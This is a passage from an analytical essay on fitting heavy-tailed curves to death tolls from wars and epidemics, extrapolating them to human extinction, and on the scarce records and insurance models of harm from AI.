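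Even when people agree on the boundaries, they may disagree about the toll. Estimates for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China usually put the dead at about 20 million, but published figures range from 10 million to 70 million. The Correlates of War data list about 111,000 battle deaths, for the second phase only. Analysts could therefore assign this war tolls that differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on whether they count civilians, famine and disease.

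Cirillo and Taleb tested their exponent by drawing each toll at random between the lowest and highest estimates in their sources, and it barely changed. They also randomly deleted up to a tenth of the conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of trials. Errors in the tolls have little effect on estimates of a heavy tail because, on a logarithmic scale, doubling or halving a toll shifts it only about a third as far as a tenfold change would. But neither test varied where one war ends and another begins.

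Because the world's population has grown, researchers must also choose whether to count raw deaths or scale them to a common population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, far fewer than the Second World War. Scaled to the world population of 2015, the rebellion would have killed about 390 million and the Second World War about 230 million. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who argues that violence has declined, favours rescaling because it approximates the average person's risk of being killed. Clauset objects that it also assumes wars become deadlier as the world's population grows, which he doubts, since it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Rescaling strongly affects whether war seems to be declining but barely changes the tail. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, α is 0.67 for raw deaths and 0.63 for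 rescaled ones.

The method of fitting can matter more. Newman fitted a power law to a catalogue of wars compiled by Small and Singer and got an exponent of 0.80. Roberts and Turcotte also fitted a power law to that catalogue, but they estimated the slope from small groups of neighbouring wars and got about 0.4. With their slope, 40 per cent of the wars above a given size exceed ten times that size, compared with 16 per cent with Newman's, so the two fits imply very different risks of enormous wars. Newman's method is more trustworthy.

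### Have great wars become rarer?

No war since 1945 has come close to the death toll of either world war, and scholars call this period the "long peace". In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that an individual's risk of violent death had fallen greatly over the centuries. If great wars have become less likely, a curve fitted to two centuries of wars overstates the present danger.

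Clauset tested whether luck could explain the calm. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of the record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then kept the dates of all 95 wars and gave each a size drawn at random from the whole record. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, at least one 64-year stretch had five or fewer large wars. He estimated that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could distinguish it from luck. If the underlying risk of war has not changed, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War within a century is about 43 per cent.

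Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from waiting times. In their record, wars that killed more than 5 million people began an average of 93 years apart, with very large variation, so several decades without one prove little. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist and author of *Only the Dead* (2019), went further. In an article from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he attributed any apparent decline in war's severity to luck and said the processes of escalation behind the world wars were still in place.

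But failing to detect a change doesn't show that nothing has changed. There have been so few large wars that Clauset's test could miss a considerable improvement, and he claims only to rule out a dramatic one. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) made a similar complaint about Braumoeller, calling the case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused".

Tests that look for a change at an unknown date have found one. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the full range of battle deaths in 95 interstate wars and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift. Earlier work had concentrated on the extreme tail, and an earlier analysis by Hjort alone had pointed to 1965. Fagan and colleagues searched for any number of changes, in civil as well as interstate wars, and trusted a date only when two versions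 of their method agreed on it. In the unscaled Correlates of War data, they found two changes, one just before the First World War and one just after the Second. This result is equally consistent with a long peace and with a "great violence" between about 1910 and 1950 that interrupted a more normal state of affairs.

The two sides also partly measure different things. In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006) found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The world's population has more than tripled since 1945, so each person's risk could fall even if wars were as frequent and as deadly as before. The number of wars can also change independently of how deadly they are. On his project page, *Trends in International Warfare*, Braumoeller links the rate at which conflicts begin to the international order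 of the time, but maintains that extremely lethal wars are no less likely than in the 1930s.

Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, though poor early records may explain some of this. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu was a once-in-91-years event around 1918 and is a once-in-400-years event at the rate at which epidemics occurred from 2000 to 2019. They let the frequency vary in their model but assumed that the distribution of intensity stayed the same, because a single curve fitted epidemics from all periods well.

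These disputes matter for estimating the chance of a great war or pandemic, but they matter less for the frequency claim. If wars have become less frequent, wars of every size may be rarer, and if the tail of the size distribution has become thinner, the largest wars will be rarer still. Neither change would leave a gap in size between ordinary wars and great ones.

### The range the records cover

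The death tolls of the worst epidemics show no obvious break. In Cirillo and Taleb's collection, the Black Death killed 137.5 million people, the plague of Justinian 62.5 million, the Spanish flu 58.5 million, HIV/AIDS 30 million and the third plague pandemic 18.5 million. Each toll is at most 2.2 times the next one on this list.

The same epidemics look less continuous when their death tolls are measured as shares of the world's population. The Black Death killed about 35 per cent of the people then alive and the plague of Justinian 29 per cent, but the next deadliest, the Antonine plague, killed only 3.7 per cent. If the tail exponent is 0.62, a gap at least that wide between the second and third deadliest epidemics would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence of a real break, especially since a gap elsewhere in the ranking would have looked just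 as striking.

Two conflicts fall in this gap, though both figures are doubtful. The An Lushan rebellion killed about 5 per cent of humanity if the toll of 13 million is right. Scholars long inferred its toll from a fall in the tax census, but that fall may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors after the rebellion. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be ten times smaller. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed about 19 per cent, but only if almost a century of fighting counts as one war.

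The frequency claim is therefore well supported for death tolls from a few thousand to tens of millions. It is much less well supported for losses between about 4 and 35 per cent of humanity, where it depends on a few ancient and medieval estimates. Neither collection contains a war or epidemic that killed a larger share of humanity than the Black Death did.

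## Extending the curve to the death of everyone

No recorded war or epidemic has come close to killing everyone, so estimating the odds of such a disaster requires extending a fitted curve past its last data point. Estimates for war range from about 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 16 trillion. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about the curve beyond the data.

### The arithmetic for war

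Clauset's power law for wars between states starts at 7,061 battle deaths and has a tail exponent of 0.53. If it holds all the way up, the chance that a war in the tail kills more than 8 billion people is

P(S > 8 billion) = (8,000,000,000 ÷ 7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000. Only 51 of the 95 wars were in the tail, so for a war of any size the chance is 51/95 of that, about 3 in 10,000. Braumoeller got the same figure from his own fit in *Only the Dead*. Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses it in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, along with an estimate that the researcher Stephen Clare built on it. Clare allowed for the possibility that war has become less dangerous since 1945 and put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1 per cent.

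Clauset extended the curve only as far as a war with a billion battle deaths. Nautilus reported his median forecast of the wait for such a war as 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 400 years and a 95 per cent chance of less than 11,000. The formula above gives almost the same median, about 1,300 years.

The figure of 3 in 10,000 is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. A toll of 8 billion is 480 times that of the largest war in the data. Clauset's tail covers 3.4 powers of ten, and reaching 8 billion adds another 2.7. Over that distance, small errors in the exponent make a large difference. Clauset gives the exponent a margin of 0.07 either way, which moves the answer from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. This range doesn't account for the possibility that a lognormal would have fitted the data just as well.

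The number is also the chance of 8 billion battle deaths, which is different from the chance of extinction. Clauset counted combatants, so 8 billion battle deaths would require everyone on Earth to have been a soldier. If one civilian died for every combatant, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough to kill everyone, and the chance would rise to about 5 in 10,000. But 8 billion deaths need not mean extinction if they are spread over time. Grilo gives the example of a war that kills 8 billion people over a century while others are being born.

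Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made a similar calculation for biological weapons and called it "naive". They used a power law with an exponent of 0.41 for war, which implies that about 1 war in 10,000 kills more than 5 billion people. They then assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause a tenth of these extreme cases, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 5 in 10 million a year. Their power law starts at one death, and starting it at 1,000 with the same exponent would make the result 17 times as high. The two factors of a tenth are guesses, and they warn that their estimates could be wrong by many powers of ten.

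Marani and colleagues extended their epidemic curve to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population. They estimate that such pandemics would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, assuming that a vaccine or treatment for a new disease takes a year to arrive.

### The population bound

If a power law with Clauset's exponent had no upper limit, 69 per cent of the wars that kill more than 8 billion people would kill more than 16 billion, which is absurd. The number of people alive sets a limit, the *population bound*, which is the only thing about the end of the curve that everybody can agree on. It determines where the curve must reach zero, but not the curve's shape before that point.

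Cirillo and Taleb needed to deal with the bound because their exponents for war and disease imply an infinite mean if nothing stops the curve. In that case, they point out, the annihilation of humanity would be only a matter of time. Their solution was to stretch the scale so that the death of everyone lies infinitely far along it. They replaced each toll Y with a *dual* value Z:

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L))

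Here L is the smallest toll counted and H is the world's population. The formula barely changes the tolls of ordinary disasters. With H at 8 billion and L close to zero, it turns a toll of 10 million into 10.006 million, 4 billion into 5.5 billion, 7.92 billion (99 per cent of humanity) into 37 billion, and 8 billion into infinity.

Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the dual values, which have no upper limit, and converted the fitted curve back into deaths:

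Y = H − (H − L) · e^(−(Z − L)/H)

Cirillo and Taleb call the average of the converted curve the *shadow mean*. It is finite, but it includes disasters larger than any in the record. For wars above 145,000 deaths, with deaths scaled to the 2015 population, the average in the record is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as much. They report that the ratio of the shadow mean to the recorded average falls from 2.88 for wars above 50,000 deaths to 1.85 for wars above a million, although the two means they print for the last group give only 1.66. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they found a shadow mean of 20.1 million, against 13.9 million in the record.

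The result does not depend much on the exact size of the population, H. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean for wars above 145,000 deaths only from 36.9 to 40.4 million. This check does not test the formula itself, and many other formulas would also map the death of everyone to infinity.

### Hard and soft cutoffs

The economist Robin Hanson had already set out two ways for the curve to end. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, separates the strength of a disaster, S, from the number of people it actually kills, D. Strength follows the power law without limit. If T is the total population, one possibility is

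D = min(T, S)

This is the *hard cutoff*. Deaths equal strength until the strength reaches the population, and anything stronger kills everyone. (Hanson's manuscript prints "max" instead of "min", which would have every minor disaster killing everyone and contradicts his own description.) The other possibility is the *soft cutoff*:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

When S is small compared with T, the last term hardly matters and D is close to S, as before. When S is very large, the number of survivors, T − D, is roughly T²/S. Doubling the disaster's strength only halves the number of survivors, so the last few people are extremely hard to kill. The chance of ending up with fewer than s survivors is proportional to s^α, which is a second power law, this time with a positive exponent.

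Hanson took the exponent for war deaths to be 0.41. He assumed that humanity needs at least 100 survivors living near one another, since groups of about 70 people seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the New World. He put the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone at roughly 1 in 1,000 with the hard cutoff, and the yearly chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people at 1 in 500,000 with the soft cutoff. These rounded figures, from what he calls a "very crude and initial analysis", differ by a factor of 500. With his exponent and the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 1,600.

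The difference comes from how much people vary in their ability to survive. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster that kills nearly everyone would need to be only a little stronger to kill the rest. If some people live on remote islands, have stockpiled food or are immune, killing everyone takes a far stronger disaster than killing 99 per cent. Hanson lists distance, wealth, intelligence, health and military strength as possible sources of variation.

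Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that European diseases killed 95 per cent of the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98 per cent of the Western Abenaki, two Native American peoples. Some members of both peoples survived, but disease has wiped out entire species, mostly amphibians and in one case a rat on Christmas Island. These cases provide little evidence about the effects of a war, or of a pathogen designed to evade natural immunity.

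Cirillo and Taleb's dual variable also implies a cutoff, which is much closer to Hanson's hard cutoff than to his soft one. The table applies all three cutoffs to Clauset's war fit, assuming a population of 8 billion and using battle deaths in place of all deaths. Each entry is the chance per war.

| Cutoff | More than 80 million die | More than 4 billion die | More than 99% die | Fewer than 100 people survive |
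|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 in 260 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Dual variable | 1 in 260 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Soft | 1 in 260 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 47 million |

The three curves agree at 80 million deaths, about five times the toll of the largest war in the data. At the death of half of humanity, they still differ by no more than a factor of 1.5. For the last 100 people, they differ by a factor of more than 15,000, and Clauset's data can't be used to determine which is right.

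The choice of cutoff affects what people should do. Under the hard cutoff, Hanson sees little point in preparing specifically for near-extinction, because hardly any disaster would leave humanity close to the borderline. The only useful course is to prevent large disasters. Under the soft cutoff, a disaster could easily leave slightly too few people, and a stocked refuge might keep enough alive for humanity to survive. In his model, halving the number of survivors humanity needs would cut the rate of extinction by about a quarter.

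### How much the ending changes the average

In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) tested how much the shadow mean depends on Cirillo and Taleb's choice of formula. He kept their exponent for epidemics and their threshold of 200,000 deaths, and changed only the end of the curve. Their dual variable gave a mean toll of 26.5 million. A power law that stops at 8 billion, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one, gave 18.3 million. A rule identical to Hanson's hard cutoff gave the highest mean, 29.9 million. About 11.5 million of that comes from the death of everyone, which under this rule happens in roughly 1 in 700 large epidemics.

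Corral shows that Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which they had described as smooth, concentrates probability on death tolls just below the total population. He sees no physical reason to expect so many epidemics that kill almost everyone.

Corral also doubts that the curve should end at the world's population, because epidemics tend to stop before they reach everyone. In a simple model where infection spreads along a branching tree, the largest outbreaks grow with the square of the tree's depth, while the population grows exponentially with depth. If real epidemics behave at all like this, the curve would start to fall steeply long before 8 billion. When Corral set the fall to begin around 80 million deaths, the mean dropped to 2.7 million, well below the 14 million in the record.

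Cirillo and Taleb are right that the average from a short record usually understates the true mean of a heavy-tailed distribution. But their estimate of "twice the average in the record" depends on how they chose to end the tail as well as on the wars they counted. Corral goes further and thinks calculating such means is pointless, because the answer reflects the model more than the data.

### Trying every curve at once

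In December 2023, Grilo tried to avoid picking a single curve by fitting all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library. He took the Correlates of War figures for combatants killed in each year from 1816 to 2014, expressed them as shares of the world's population, and fitted the distributions to the deadliest tenth of the years. Assuming that combatants make up half of all war deaths, he calculated from each fit the annual chance that a war kills everyone. The median across the 100 best fits was 6.36 × 10^(−14), or about once in 16 trillion years.

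His power law gave 0.0122 per cent a year, almost exactly Clare's figure, so using yearly death tolls instead of whole wars made little difference. Changing the type of curve made more difference. The generalized Pareto distribution gave exactly zero, because its fitted shape parameter was negative, which capped the death toll, and the cap was below the whole population. Among the 102 curves that matched the data about equally well, the annual chance of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7 per cent.

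In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, several readers objected to using the median. They argued that if the data don't show which curve is right, the overall chance of extinction is the average of the curves' estimates, weighted by how plausible each curve is, and a few high values will dominate it. The unweighted average of the same 100 fits is 0.132 per cent a year, about 20 billion times the median. Grilo replied that such an average discards the information in the low estimates, and that matching Clare's figure would require at least 14.8 per cent of wars that kill a tenth of humanity in a year to go on to kill everyone, which he finds far too high. Clare thought that percentage high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and accepted that his own estimate might be about ten times too large.

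The objectors have the stronger argument, but a plain average is the wrong method because some of the curves are not credible. Grilo notes elsewhere that a 5 per cent annual chance of extinction would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The power law is compatible with that survival, since a species facing its annual risk of 0.0122 per cent would very probably last six centuries. Anyone who gives the power law even a 1 per cent chance of holding all the way up to extinction must accept an annual risk of at least 1 in a million, about 19 million times Grilo's median.

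In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo repeated the exercise on a longer record, which covers conflicts from 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. The generalized Pareto distribution gave an extinction risk of 0.035 per cent a year instead of zero. He put more weight on power laws fitted to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. Fitting nearly half of the years reproduced Clare's figure, but fitting only the worst 32 gave 9 in a trillion, because the tail falls sharply once yearly deaths pass about 0.1 per cent of humanity.

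That sharp fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The deadliest years are from the early seventeenth century and the Thirty Years' War, and consecutive years of one war are not independent observations. Grilo also multiplied the deaths in those years by about twelve to correct for missing records, based on a rough guess by the historian of conflict who compiled the data. Clauset's overall verdict on Grilo's first analysis was that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and he warned that chance alone often makes the top of a true power law look too steep.

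### Past the edge of the record

More data of the same kind would not help much, because events large enough to distinguish the curves are rare and nobody would survive to record one that killed everyone. Corral calculated that his rival curves for epidemics, apart from those that fall early, diverge only above about a billion deaths. A record of 72 epidemics has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one that large. For war, Clauset's fit implies one conflict with a billion battle deaths about every 1,900 years.

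War itself also changes over such long periods. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could reach Gaul but had no effect on anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere. Clare notes that about a third of the Correlates of War data comes from before 1900, when nobody could have fought a war across several continents on the scale of the Second World War, and that there are now more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo doubts that better weapons make much difference, because ways of preventing harm usually improve alongside ways of causing it, and he finds no clear trend since 1400 in the share of humanity that conflict kills. His argument is reasonable for wars of ordinary size but less reassuring for the most extreme ones, since a single use of a new weapon could matter more than the average over the past six centuries.

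One commenter applied Grilo's method to asteroids and noted that deaths from impacts over the past 200 years would imply that an impact killing a billion people is practically impossible, though other evidence about collisions could overturn that conclusion. Grilo answered that the war data come much closer to extinction than the asteroid data do. This is true, and it makes the extrapolation shorter. Another commenter imagined using deaths in traffic and factory accidents to show that AI, being a machine, could not wipe out humanity. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because car accidents don't involve whatever might make advanced AI dangerous. A curve can only be extended to events that arise in the same way as those it was fitted to, and whether they do has to be established on other grounds.

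Knowing how disasters unfold could narrow the range more than further curve-fitting. A war needs armies, supplies and governments, and might stop when they collapse. A pathogen needs people to infect, and spreads less easily as survivors become fewer and more scattered. These limits favour an early bend or a soft cutoff, but only for disasters that destroy what sustains them.

The choice of cutoff also decides whether the frequency claim holds at extinction. If the hard cutoff is right, Clauset's fit makes a war about 190 times as likely to kill everyone as to leave some survivors but no more than 80 million. The distribution would then have a real break just before extinction. If the soft cutoff is right, there is no break, and only about 1 in 1,350 of the wars that kill more than 99 per cent of humanity would leave fewer than 100 people. The records of wars and epidemics fit both cutoffs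 equally well. They support a continuum across the middle of the scale, but whether it continues to the death of everyone depends on assumptions that we cannot test against those records.

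## Records and loss models of harm from AI

Unlike records of wars and epidemics, records of harm from AI do not cover even the middle of the severity scale. By late 2026 several organisations kept databases of AI incidents, and insurers and statisticians had begun to model AI losses, but nobody appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to recorded harm from AI. The closest substitutes are data on the cost of cyber incidents and on the behaviour of language models under test, and neither shows how many people an AI disaster would kill.

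### What a usable record would need

Clauset could fit a curve to the sizes of wars because the Correlates of War project applied one minimum size and counted the same thing in every war. A comparable record for AI would list every event above some size, measure all of them in one unit, and include at least a few dozen large ones.

A record of harm from AI would need a rule for what counts as one event. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people, an editor could log one incident or 10,000, and the choice would change the tail of the severity distribution, much as splitting the Hundred Years' War into several wars does. Cause is also hard to establish, since a death may follow a conversation with a chatbot without the chatbot having caused it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on seven years of editing such records,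 concludes that uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable.

### The incident databases

The main public source on harm from AI is the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports, largely from the press, that anyone can submit and editors review. Entries can include fatal car crashes and fake videos of politicians. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the reports and rate each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy. A post on the database's website calls this automated grading a proof of concept. Simon Mylius, who helped build the tracker, told TIME that the database mixes so many technologies that it is "very, very difficult to see patterns".

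The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) sorts actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and potential harm into hazards and serious hazards. A government can use the cut points between these categories to decide which events to worry about, but a count of "disasters" would not show how much worse one disaster was than another.

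The MIT grades have a similar limitation. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026, of which 567 involved malicious actors and 314 involved failures or limitations of AI systems. They adapted the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how concentrated each type of harm is, and did not try to fit a tail. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated, though this may be partly because most incidents do no harm of those kinds.

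If the data were death tolls that followed a power law, a statistician could calculate the exponent from their Gini index. An index of 0.5, for example, would mean α = 1.5. But the data are ratings, and an incident rated 5 is not five times as bad as one rated 1. A rough fit would be possible if the grades had known numerical boundaries and enough incidents fell in the upper ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) classed 96 per cent of incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2014 and 2025 as negligible or minor, and only three incidents as substantial. Giving the substantial ones a weight of 10 produced a slight upward trend in severity, but chance could plausibly explain it.

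### Why press reports cannot give a tail exponent

Even exact death tolls would be a biased sample if they came from news reports, because journalists are more likely to cover large accidents than small ones. Suppose death tolls from AI accidents have a tail exponent (α) of 1.5, and the press reports 1 per cent of accidents that kill one person, 10 per cent of those that kill 100 and all of those that kill 10,000 or more. Up to 10,000 deaths, the chance of a report then rises with the square root of the death toll, which lowers the exponent in the record by 0.5. An analyst would find α = 1 and conclude that, of the accidents above any given size, 10 per cent are more than ten times that size, when the true figure is about 3 per cent. Above 10,000 deaths the recorded curve would steepen to its true slope, and the analyst might mistake this bend for a feature of AI accidents.

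Nobody knows the reporting rates, which change over time, so nobody can correct for them. Reports increase as public interest in AI grows, while failures that become routine stop being news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself warns of sampling bias from voluntary reporting.

A larger collection of news would not remove this bias. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents, averaging just under five reports each. The number of reports per incident roughly follows a power law in the tail, with an exponent of about 2.53. This heavy-tailed distribution describes how much attention incidents received rather than the harm they caused, and a celebrity deepfake can attract more coverage than a fatal accident.

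### What insurers have found

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies can insure AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. It reports that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use, but the worst ones are becoming more expensive.

For the first finding, they built two indices, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80 per cent. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 variants in which they left out one or two data series.

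The fall in the ratio is reassuring for someone deciding whether to use an AI system once, but less so for society as a whole, because the incident index still nearly quadrupled. The index also mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented, and weights a harmless violation the same as a disaster. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their data are noisy, cover only three years and give no information about the distribution of losses.

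The evidence that the largest losses are growing is a set of examples. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Wrongful death suits against AI companies followed, and Trout and colleagues think some could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also point to Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

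These cases make it plausible that the tail is getting heavier, but they don't measure it. Longer records tend to contain larger losses even if the tail hasn't changed. With α = 1, nearly four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about four times as large. The increase from one airline fare to tens of millions of dollars is far larger, but Trout and colleagues chose the cases by hand, and the later sums are claims or guesses at settlements.

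Many of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusions. Trout and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents and also did the analysis of incidents and usage. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Rising losses and a falling incident rate make insurance look both necessary and affordable. However, the paper includes its method and a long list of its biases, so readers can judge the evidence.

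### How heavy tails defeat diversification

Insurance normally works because losses average out across many policies. If losses are independent and have finite variance, fluctuations in an insurer's total payout grow only with the square root of the number of policies, so an insurer with 100 policies needs about a tenth as much spare capital per policy as an insurer with one.

Trout and colleagues warn that diversification can fail if one loss can dwarf all the others. If losses follow a power law with α below 1, the total loss in a bad year grows roughly as n^(1/α), where n is the number of policies. With α = 0.5, selling 100 policies instead of one makes the loss in an equally rare bad year about 10,000 times as large, so the insurer needs about 100 times as much capital for each policy. With α = 1.5, diversification still works, but slowly. Selling 100 policies reduces the capital needed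 per policy to about a fifth, compared with about a tenth for thin-tailed losses.

Insurers can avoid the worst of this by capping each payout, and most caps for AI are currently in the tens of millions of dollars. With caps in place, insurers can again reduce their risk by pooling many policies, provided the losses are independent. AI losses may not be, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so one defect could trigger thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues note, however, that many developers keep a rival supplier's model as a backup and that companies patch flaws quickly. No failure of this kind has yet caused a major loss.

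They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that. The $50 billion figure is a rough estimate of the point at which private money runs out and governments have to pay, so it doesn't depend on a gap in the sizes of losses.

### Modelling events that have not happened

Without a record of losses, an analyst can try to build a distribution from imagined events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period t is the sum of a random number of random losses:

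X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate λ, N(t) is the number that occur over a period of length t, and each Z is the size of one catastrophe. If the average size is μ, the expected loss over the period is λμt. For example, a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and kills 10,000 people adds 200 expected deaths a year.

To use this model, an analyst needs the distribution of Z. For a new medicine that might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so they only need to find out how often it happens. For advanced AI, the list of things that could go wrong is incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the usual mathematics of probability applies only to events that someone can describe and tell apart, so nobody can specify the distribution of severities without first having some idea of the events.

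One model sorts catastrophes into three groups: those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. In the model, events can only move towards the last group, because people record what they imagine and never forget it. An analyst who relies on history alone misses most of what people could have imagined. If a catastrophe carries 200 expected deaths a year and the analyst has a one-in-four chance of thinking of it unaided, the estimate will on average leave out 150 of those deaths.

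Carpenter and colleagues propose imagining catastrophes systematically. An agency would write a detailed scenario, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their answers with estimates for real events, publish the result and write another scenario. The American government's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind direction. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a case in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people.

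Carpenter and colleagues are right that a severity distribution for AI needs a list of scenarios, because there is no record of hundreds of past cases to use instead. They overstate their case if they mean that every severity distribution needs such a list. Researchers could fit curves to wars without listing every way a war could start because they had hundreds of past wars and assumed that future ones would arise in much the same way.

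Imagined scenarios can improve an estimate of risk, but they are poor evidence about whether AI catastrophes come in all sizes. If writers produce one scenario with 5,000 deaths and another with 5 million, the gap may exist only because nobody wrote one with 200,000. A writer who sets out to cover every size will produce a smooth spread. Nobody can check the underwriters' figures against real losses, because the events never happened. The model treats the underwriters' errors as averaging out to zero, but they would not if all the underwriters overlooked the same danger.

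Insurers have sometimes estimated risk well with little data. Trout and colleagues report that insurers in the 1970s put the rate of serious nuclear accidents at about one in 400 years of reactor operation, which later proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time gave a rate of one in 20,000. Estimating the size of an AI catastrophe is harder, because the nuclear insurers were estimating how often accidents would happen, and their engineers could inspect the reactors.

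### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

Another approach is to start with a hazard that people have already measured. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the borrowed curve a *lookalike distribution*. His example is a warehouse that replaces conventional picking machines with AI-driven robots. The analyst takes the distribution already fitted to the old machines and assumes that the robots usually behave the same way. With a small probability ε, however, the outcome comes from a generalized Pareto distribution with a heavy tail:

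F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) · F_lookalike(t) + ε · F_tail(t)

Each F gives the chance that the outcome is at most t. Experts choose ε, which sets how often extreme failures occur, and the shape parameter ξ, which sets how extreme they can be. The analyst then revises both as data on the robots come in.

The method is sensible for estimating ordinary delays and costs, which is what Perrier uses it for. For catastrophes, the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' choices. Suppose the lookalike is a conventional control system whose failures never kill more than 1,000 people, and experts decide that one AI failure in 1,000 comes from the heavy tail, with a scale σ of 1,000 deaths. The chance that a failure kills more than a million people is then 1 in 250 million if ξ is 0.5, 1 in a million if ξ is 1, and 1 in 130,000 if ξ is 1.5. The highest of these chances is about 1,900 times the lowest,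 and the distribution borrowed from the control system doesn't affect any of them.

New data would correct a bad guess only slowly. If one failure in a thousand is extreme, an analyst would need tens of thousands of failures to collect the few dozen extreme ones needed to estimate ξ. The analyst can therefore use the method to state an opinion about the tail clearly, but the similarity between the old and new hazards does little to support that opinion.

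### Cyber losses

Among harms whose tail has been measured, cyber incidents are probably the most similar to AI harm. Both spread through shared software, and one flaw can affect thousands of organisations at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* studies events that hit at least two organisations, using a language model to find more than 150 of them in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. It measures an event's size by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year, because policy limits and deductibles make insurance payouts a poor measure of total cost. All four known billion-dollar events in the period ranked among the ten largest.

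A power law was a plausible fit, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. That implies a tail exponent between about 0.7 and 0.85, close to the estimates for wars and epidemics. The paper estimates that an event 100 times as large as the biggest event in those years would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

They call events that cost less than $1 billion "kittens" and larger ones "cats", and assume that the two differ only in size. Other organisations set the threshold for a catastrophe at $250 million, $500 million or $800 million. These differences suggest that the losses themselves have no obvious dividing line.

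Researchers who model AI losses already use cyber data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) matched its categories of loss from AI agents to 10,036 of 10,037 recorded cyber incidents. The match shows that the categories are realistic but, as the paper points out, not how often AI agents will cause such losses.

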